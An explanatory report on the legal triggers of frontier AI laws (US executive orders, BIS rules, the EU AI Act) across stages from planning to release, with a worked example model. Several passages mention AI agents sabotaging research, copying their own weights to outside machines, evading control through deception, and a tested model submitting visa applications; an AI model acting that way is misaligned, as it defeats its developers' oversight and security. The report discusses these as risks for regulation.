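# When Frontier AI Laws Apply: Training, Internal Use and Release

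## The stages of a frontier model's life and what can trigger a legal duty

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models write software, answer questions on almost any subject and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Legislators fear that these abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that a developer could lose control of a model. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. China requires providers of AI services to file with its internet regulator. The United States had federal reporting rules under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

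Frontier AI laws impose duties at very different times. One law may require a notice before training starts, while another imposes no duties until the first outside customer gets access. The fact or event that makes a duty apply is its trigger, and much of the difference between these laws is in which triggers they use.

### From planning to release and after

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that overlap in practice, from data collection to updates after deployment. A legal account needs a slightly different division, because a plan or a decision can also trigger a legal duty. The relevant stages are planning, the main training run, post-training, evaluation, internal use, release, and the period after release.

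In the planning stage, developers decide on computing infrastructure three to twelve months before training and design the model one to three months before, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. They run small trials two to six weeks ahead and commit the hardware in the last two weeks. These figures are informed guesses, because AI companies keep their schedules private. A model that is only planned cannot hurt anyone, and an authority that knew of the plan could still prevent the training and everything after it. Some choices at this stage are final in practice. A developer who plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) cannot change the training data afterwards, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends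 a risk analysis before development begins.

In the main training run, also called pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data while tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust its weights. This takes weeks or months and produces the first thing worth stealing, the model's weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval rules for frontier AI, dates the risk of theft to the start of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a developer can end the risks from public or in-house use by ending that use, but halting a training run doesn't remove the weights already saved. An authority could still stop the run or require better security, but somebody has to guard the weights for as long as they exist.

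Post-training makes the raw model useful through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It usually takes far less computation than the main training run, but the model's abilities can increase sharply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. New skills can make new harms possible, and METR thinks an agent with unintended goals could start to misbehave while its developers are still fine-tuning it. At this point, an authority could still require the developer to train safeguards into the model before anyone relies on it.

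Developers alternate between training and testing a model until it performs as they want. Testing gives the first real evidence of what the model can do. It also carries some danger, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) mentions loss of control during tests and leaks of the weights. But an authority that saw the results could still block both internal use and release, and would for the first time have a good idea whether it should.

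Internal use begins when the developer's own staff put the model to work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often run in-house versions that comply with any request, and that they can give a model access no customer's copy would get, including access to proprietary code and company servers and the ability to launch new training runs. An employee could misuse such a model, and an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. METR assessed these risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, according to its *June 2026 progress report*. At this stage, an authority could still prevent any harm that needs outside users. It would probably struggle to prevent other harms, because internal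 use produces no customer complaints or press coverage, and because a model can go from experiment to daily tool without anyone deciding that it should.

Release gives outsiders access to the model. Many developers keep the weights and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API), while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, release immediately increases the number of people who might misuse the model or find uses its developers never thought of. METR is also interested in the earlier stages, but it accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through the API. An authority can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only before its release.

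After release, an authority's options depend on who holds the weights. If users find a dangerous ability in a model behind an API, the developer can cut off access until it has a fix, and an authority with the right powers can order it to. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and modified copies are hard to trace. The developer also keeps fine-tuning the model and connecting it to new tools, so a year later it may do things that nobody tested at release. That leaves an authority mostly with learning about incidents quickly and preventing the next one.

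### Four things a law must fix

A legislator who wants to attach a duty to any of these stages must decide whom the duty binds, which models it covers, what event triggers it, and how long the developer has to comply. The EU's notification rule, explained in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), illustrates all four. The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting a threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will.

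A gap in one of the four can make the others ineffective. If a law picks out models by size but binds only developers above a certain revenue, a small company with a very large model may owe little. The event is the hardest to pin down, as the word "deploy" shows. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety group Apollo Research, examined over 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release; some definitions expressly include internal use. The US state laws define it more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. So a developer whose staff use a new model every day may have deployed it under one law but not under another.

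Some deadlines fall after the event that triggers them, like the EU's two-week deadline. Others fall on or before the event, as when a developer must publish a document by the day of release, and some recur every quarter or every year. The time allowed can start from a measurement or from the developer's knowledge. Knowledge usually comes first, so starting from it gives the authority more warning, but makes a late notice harder to prove because the authority must show what the developer knew.

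### Kinds of duty

Under a duty to notify, the developer must tell an authority something, for instance that a large training run is coming, but can carry on without waiting for an answer. Under a duty to publish, it must make information public, which lets researchers, journalists and competitors check what it has written. Under a duty to assess, it must test the model and judge the risk. This duty alone gives outsiders no information, so it needs to be paired with a duty to report or publish the result. A duty to register means entering the developer, the model or the service on an official list. McKernon and colleagues argue for national registries of frontier models, mainly so that governments know which models exist and who is responsible for them, and they would keep the registries free of licensing conditions. Approval is the heaviest duty, because the developer must wait until the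 authority agrees.

Only an approval requirement can by itself stop a developer from going ahead. After a notice or registration, the authority needs a separate power, and enough time, to act on what it has learned. Registration can come close to approval if officials may refuse an entry. Both kinds of requirement can apply early in older industries. McKernon and colleagues point out that US drug makers must register a new drug before clinical trials, pesticide makers must register before manufacture, and nuclear facilities face review from the design phase onwards.

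### Training compute and the example model

Several of the laws use training compute to decide which models count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model. Its attraction for a legislator is timing: a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter, a cheap way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The usual rule of thumb is:

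FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The formula multiplies by six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the model and about four more to work out how to correct each parameter. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

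The laws are easier to compare if one follows a single invented model through all of them. The example model has 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and its developer trains it on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a model about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on roughly three times as much text. One can also calculate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. At 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak of an Nvidia H100, and 40% utilisation, about 35,000 chips would finish the training run in 100 days.

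The main training run starts on 1 February 2027 and uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 100 days. Post-training adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Event | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | Main training run starts | 0 |
| 9 | 9 February | Total passes the EU threshold | 10^25 |
| 84 | 25 April | Total passes the threshold in the US state laws | 10^26 |
| 100 | 11 May | Main training run ends | 1.2 × 10^26 |
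| 130 | 10 June | Post-training ends and internal use starts | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 200 | 19 August | Release | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The developer is a Californian company with revenue above $500 million a year, and it sells its models worldwide.

The developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it knows well before 1 February that the model will pass 10^25, which happens on day 9. It can be less sure of passing 10^26, because the European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, and that margin would put the total anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. Post-training uses a sixth as much compute as the main run. That is slightly above the 14% that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024 as the largest share they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model, but developers have since come to rely more on post-training for new capabilities. The Commission counts post-training towards the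 total but not computation used only to evaluate the model.

### Early duties and late ones

The argument for early duties is that thieves, careless employees and misbehaving AI agents can all do damage before a model is released. METR compares frontier AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before anyone uses the product. If the developer plans to publish the weights, any check has to come before release because publication can't be reversed.

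However, developers have little to report early on. Erben and colleagues rate compute estimates at the infrastructure stage as very uncertain, and a developer cannot supply test results for a model it has not trained. McKernon and colleagues add that developers train many models the public never sees, including some of the GPT-3 family, and that paperwork for each would hinder research and burden both laboratories and officials. They favor registration before public deployment, though they grant that governments should in the long term get some insight into models during development.

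The case for early duties depends largely on how much happens inside the company before release. Since McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024, agents have begun doing significant engineering work in the laboratories, which makes it harder to treat release as the point where the danger starts. METR now prefers periodic risk assessments of a whole company to a single assessment when a model is released. The objections to early duties are strong against early approval, because an authority would have to rule on a model that neither it nor the developer has seen, but weak against a notice, which needs little more than a compute estimate the developer has already made for its own budget. Erben and colleagues would place that notice in the last days or fortnight before training, when the developer has committed the hardware but has not yet used most of the computation. For the example model, that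 means the second half of January 2027.

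## The US executive order of 2023 and its reports on training runs

For a little under fifteen months, the US government required AI companies to report their largest training runs, including planned ones. President Biden created this duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to frontier developers. No federal measure since has attached a binding duty to planning or training a model.

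### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined such a model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of its own training data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to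 stop users from using these abilities.

These companies had to report their ongoing and planned training and how they secured it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

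The reporting duty applied before, during and after training, because a company has plans before training starts, weights from its first day, and most red-team results after it ends. The duty did not depend on release, so a company that trained a covered model and kept it for its own staff would have had to file the same reports as one that sold it through an app.

The other duty applied to anyone, individuals included, who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Commerce was to define the exact thresholds for both duties, and the order supplied interim ones:

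| Covered item | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

Biological models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and are far smaller than general-purpose ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered none of them. The example developer's chips would pass 10^23 operations two hours into the run. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the threshold applied to clusters that could train a covered model in about a month.

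The reporting duty covered planned training, but the interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, read literally, excluded models still being planned. Commerce took the broader view and sent its first questions to companies planning such models as well as those already developing them.

### The Defense Production Act and the objections to it

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where a statute has already given the president power over them. For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information and reports from "any person", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. (A separate provision told Commerce to propose rules under which cloud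 companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. It relied on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.)

Commerce explained the link to defence in a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and Commerce argued that they would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, whether an enemy could disable or steal them, and what an enemy might do with them. Each item in section 4.2 relates to some part of this argument.

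Critics doubted that defence was the real purpose. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that concerns about societal harms such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while its testing and reporting requirements relied on "a Cold War–era law". The White House gave this objection some support when Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told reporters that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Carrier Management (2024). That is a reason for a product safety law, which Congress had not passed for AI.

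Commerce had a stronger legal basis for a single survey than for a permanent reporting duty. It regularly surveys industries under the Act about their employment, finances and production. A standing requirement to announce every large training run months ahead looks more like regulation, and whether the Act can support one was still unresolved when the order was revoked. Section 4.2 only let the government collect information, so Commerce could not use it to delay a training run or a release. The Act's confidentiality rules generally kept the answers from the public.

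### What companies reported

The Commerce Department issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Major AI developers and computing providers had answered it by that September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had told the department the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and which large clusters they owned.

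Commerce did not name the companies or describe their answers, so outsiders can't judge how useful the answers were. In September 2024, the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the lowest threshold. A duty limited to finished models would have applied to almost none, so the duty to report plans probably mattered most at the time.

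The government also began testing new models before their release. Section 4.2 gave it no right to copies of the models, and it tested them under voluntary agreements between its AI Safety Institute and two leading developers.

### The proposed quarterly rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to turn the one-off survey into a regular duty. Companies would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete notice or answer, and seven days to clarify an answer, though it could ask for more time to clarify.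 A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

The BIS proposal would have required a notice for any AI training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so companies would not have had to predict what an unfinished model could do. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. BIS also raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey. The rule would have applied to US citizens and residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign company training abroad would not have had to report, even if it had millions of American customers.

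Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). Compute is certainly a rough measure of danger, but a company made to report unnecessarily would have had little extra work. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report.

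The timing is easier to criticise. Reports are due every three months and cover the next six, so a company that plans well ahead would give three to six months' notice of a run. Erben and colleagues favour two weeks or less. Longer notice gives officials more time to ask questions, but the company may change the model's size or postpone the run after reporting it.

### The example model under the order

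Suppose the order were still in force and BIS had adopted the rule as proposed. The example developer starts its main training run on 1 February 2027. If it has planned the run by 15 October 2026, its first notice is due that day, 109 days before training starts, because the notice covers everything planned until 15 April 2027. The company might argue that the run falls outside this window because it will not pass 10^26 operations until 25 April. On that reading, the first notice is due on 15 January 2027, still 17 days before training starts.

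The rule sets BIS no deadline for sending its questions. If it sends them on the day of each notice, the dates are as follows:

| Notice due | Stage of the example model | Answers due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | Planning | 14 November 2026 |
| 15 January 2027 | Last weeks of planning | 14 February 2027 |
| 15 April 2027 | Day 74, main training run | 15 May 2027 |
| 15 July 2027 | Day 165, internal use | 14 August 2027 |

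The July notice would be the first after the end of post-training, so BIS would probably get the results of the final red-team tests in August, five days before the release on 19 August. The results would arrive before the release only by chance. If the developer had released the model on 1 August, it would have broken no rule, and the answers could have come two weeks after the release. Starting internal use on 10 June would not require a notice either, although questions sent in July could cover it.

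The developer's 35,000 chips have a combined peak of 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third of the cluster threshold, so the developer would not have to report them separately. If it trained nothing else of that size, it would have to keep confirming this every quarter until April 2029.

### How the order ended

None of this will happen, because Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which lists Biden-era orders and actions to rescind. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, but Trump would have needed both houses of Congress to repeal the reporting duty if it had been in a statute.

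A finished regulation would have been somewhat harder to remove, since an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it withdraws one. BIS did not finish its regulation in time. It published the proposal more than ten months after the order, and the comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the proposal at the "final rule stage". The entry was not new and had probably stayed on the list by default, because the proposal's stated purpose was to implement an order that had been revoked.

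The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a later president could use it to demand the same reports, but would face the same objections.

### The federal position now

With the reporting duty gone, states passed frontier AI laws of their own, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It claims, among other things, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order puts no duty on developers at any stage, and it can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues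 that no president or agency can do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before.

Congress could override the states by passing a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a milder draft. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those laws would presumably include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In exchange, the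 leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The timing of the audits would not depend on what stage a company's models had reached. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Congress has not enacted it.

The administration's own measure on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, does refer to a stage. Signed on 2 June 2026, it invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and Trump postponed signing it after industry objections, according to PPC Land. For the example model, the 30 days would begin on 20 July 2027, well after the developer's staff had started using it. Developers can decline, and officials can't block a release, according to Tech Times's *Trump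 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order also expressly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. An incident triggers this reporting, and it can happen at any stage from training onwards.

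The newest federal dates come from a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

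These dates are the same for all six companies and do not depend on what stage any model has reached. If the example developer joined the accord, its internal standards would happen to be due the day before its main training run begins. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the developer could train the model, use it internally and release it before any auditor had reported.

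## The EU AI Act: notice during training, duties at market placement

The deadlines in the European Union's AI Act depend on a model's stage. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it normally knows this before training starts. Most of its documents are due later, when it places the model on the EU market. Between those dates, the Commission expects the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies that early.

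The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Its changes included a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The package seems to have left the rules for frontier models unchanged. The Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 with the Omnibus's changes marked, shows no changes to the notice procedure, and the enforcement date stayed the same.

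### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for those with systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training used.

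Article 51 gives a general-purpose model two ways into the heavier category. One is automatic and applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, and the Commission can change that threshold through secondary legislation. The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so the same model might qualify one year and fall short a few years later.

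The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the threshold, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact under criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The extra duties then begin on the day the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

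A provider whose model passes the threshold can contest the presumption when it sends its notice, but it bears the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Benchmark results can help its case, as can forecasts of them if the model is still in training. Safeguards can't, because the Commission thinks a model with good safeguards still carries the risk they are meant to reduce. The American order of 2023 similarly disregarded safeguards in its definition. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and the example model will exceed it fourteen times over.

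A provider that contests the classification must still comply while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

### The two-week notice

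Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider usually knows before the model meets the threshold. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, explains that training takes a lot of planning, including the allocation of computing resources, so a provider can know the total compute before training ends. The Commission concludes in its guidelines that providers should estimate the total before they start the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must send the notice. If it is below, they must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, because extra post-training could still raise the total above the threshold.

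The notice gives the compute estimate to two significant figures, for instance 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it. The provider sends the notice through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents.

A provider can base the estimate on the model's design or on its hardware, using the two calculations from the first section. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company has another model write training examples and keeps them private, it must count the compute for writing all of them, including those it discards. If it builds a model by merging the weights of older ones, it must also count the compute used to train them.

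The Commission does not count failed experiments, research whose only product is know-how, or the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also does not count the training of a parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A company could therefore distil a very capable model into one whose own count stays below 10^25. Under the guidelines, it would not have to notify the Commission of the smaller model, and the Commission would have to find that model and designate it.

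The example model will clearly pass the threshold. What is less clear is the day on which this "becomes known". The guidelines name no particular day, only that the estimate should precede the main run. The possible dates are:

| Start of the two weeks | Date in 2027 | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the model's design, a month before training | 1 January | 15 January |
| Developer commits the hardware | 18 January | 1 February |
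| Developer makes its estimate on the last day before training | 31 January | 14 February |
| Total passes 10^25 FLOP | 9 February | 23 February |

The last row doesn't apply because this developer wasn't taken by surprise. The deadline is probably best counted from when the developer commits the hardware, because recital 112 refers to the allocation of computing resources. The notice would then be due on 1 February 2027, the day the main training run starts and eight days before the model passes the threshold. The requirement to notify "without delay" suggests sending it sooner.

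The American rule proposed in 2024 would have required a first notice on 15 October 2026, three and a half months earlier. But the EU deadline depends on the model, not on a quarterly calendar, so a training run planned at short notice cannot fall between two reporting dates. The timing is also close to what Erben and colleagues recommended.

### The exclusion for research and development

A notice before training is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its placement on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(3), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is the provider of a model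 only if it places that model on the market. On a literal reading, the example developer would have no general-purpose model until 19 August 2027 and would not be a provider before then either, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission in January.

Companies and their lawyers were still asking what the Act required during development in the spring before the rules took effect, as Bertuzzi reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (2025). The Commission answered that July. It said that a model's lifecycle starts with the main training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Smaller trial runs that come earlier are not part of the lifecycle, so the exclusion covers only those early runs and any models that their developers never put on the market.

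The duty to notify also depends on the developer's intention. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the European Commission expected notices from companies that were training a systemic-risk model, or planning to, "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise calls for notice of models "to be placed on the EU market". A company can therefore owe a notice before it becomes a provider.

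This reading is persuasive for the notice. Article 52 mentions a threshold that "will be met", and those words would serve almost no purpose if the duty began at market placement, when the main training is over. The Commission hardly needs its lifecycle argument here, and the argument doesn't quite fit, since a notice can fall due in January, before the model's lifecycle has begun.

The argument that the Act requires risk assessment and security during training is weaker. It rests largely on recitals 114 and 115, which call for measures throughout the model's lifecycle, but recitals only help to interpret a law and are not binding by themselves. Under recital 25, however, product-oriented research, testing and development should stay outside the Act until market placement. The Commission's guidelines don't bind companies either. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the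 Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

What a developer owed during training may depend heavily on whether it later releases the model in the EU. A developer that abandons the model before release, or never offers it in the EU, has a good argument that it owed nothing beyond the notice, and perhaps not even that. A developer that does release it there is in a worse position, because the Commission regards the model on sale in August as the same model that was in training in February. Officials can therefore ask what the developer did about the model's risks during training.

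Article 2(6) separately excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion has no end date, but a company that intends to sell its model can't easily claim it. Apollo Research argues that the exclusion for development can end before any sale, once a company starts using a system in-house.

### What counts as placing on the market

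A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This includes companies based outside Europe and models supplied for free, such as a free chatbot. The Commission's examples include access through an API or cloud service, a public download, a physical copy, a copy on a customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store, and some purely internal uses.

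A developer that sells a product containing its model, such as a writing assistant, places the model on the market even if it never offers the model separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, describes an exception for models used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so the example developer could not use it.

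A developer that supplies its model only to customers outside the EU may still have duties under the Act. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model enters the EU market too. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the duties pass to the company that sells the product. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains responsible for it, because hosting a model doesn't make the host its provider. A company that hires another firm to build a model and then markets it under its own name is the provider.

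Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too. As a guide, the Commission counts a company as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the example model, that is 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 39 days on the developer's own chips, and few customers will use that much. If the customer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the developer's chips would reach in under three days. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore expose its customers to a limit fourteen times lower. A customer that crosses the limit must send the Commission its own notice.

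A model is placed on the EU market only once. If the example developer releases the model in the EU on 19 August 2027 and fine-tunes it every month afterwards, the Commission still treats it as one model with one placement date. The developer could unintentionally bring that date forward by giving one European customer free access in July, which would probably count as the first supply because payment doesn't matter. If the developer instead launched in America in August and held the model back from Europe until November, the documents required at placement would not be due until November, but the deadline for the notice would stay the same, provided the developer had planned a European launch from the start.

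### Duties before, at and after placement

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models and mostly requires them to record and share information. Providers must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. They must also give separate information to companies that build on the model, without being asked, so that those companies understand what it can do and where it fails. Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

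Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside system, which can happen months before release.

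On the Commission's reading, the duties fall on the example developer as follows:

| Duty | Article | When it applies | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 52 | Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold | By 1 February 2027 |
| Apply a copyright policy | 53 | Throughout the model's life | From 1 February 2027 |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Throughout the model's life | From 1 February 2027 |
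| Secure the model and its hardware | 55 | Throughout the model's life | From 1 February 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | 55 | Once the model passes the threshold | From 9 February 2027 |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | 54 | Before placement | By 18 August 2027 |
| Have technical documentation ready | 53 | At placement, with updates afterwards | 19 August 2027 |
| Inform companies that build on the model | 53 | At placement, with updates afterwards | 19 August 2027 |
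| Publish a summary of training content | 53 | At placement | 19 August 2027 |

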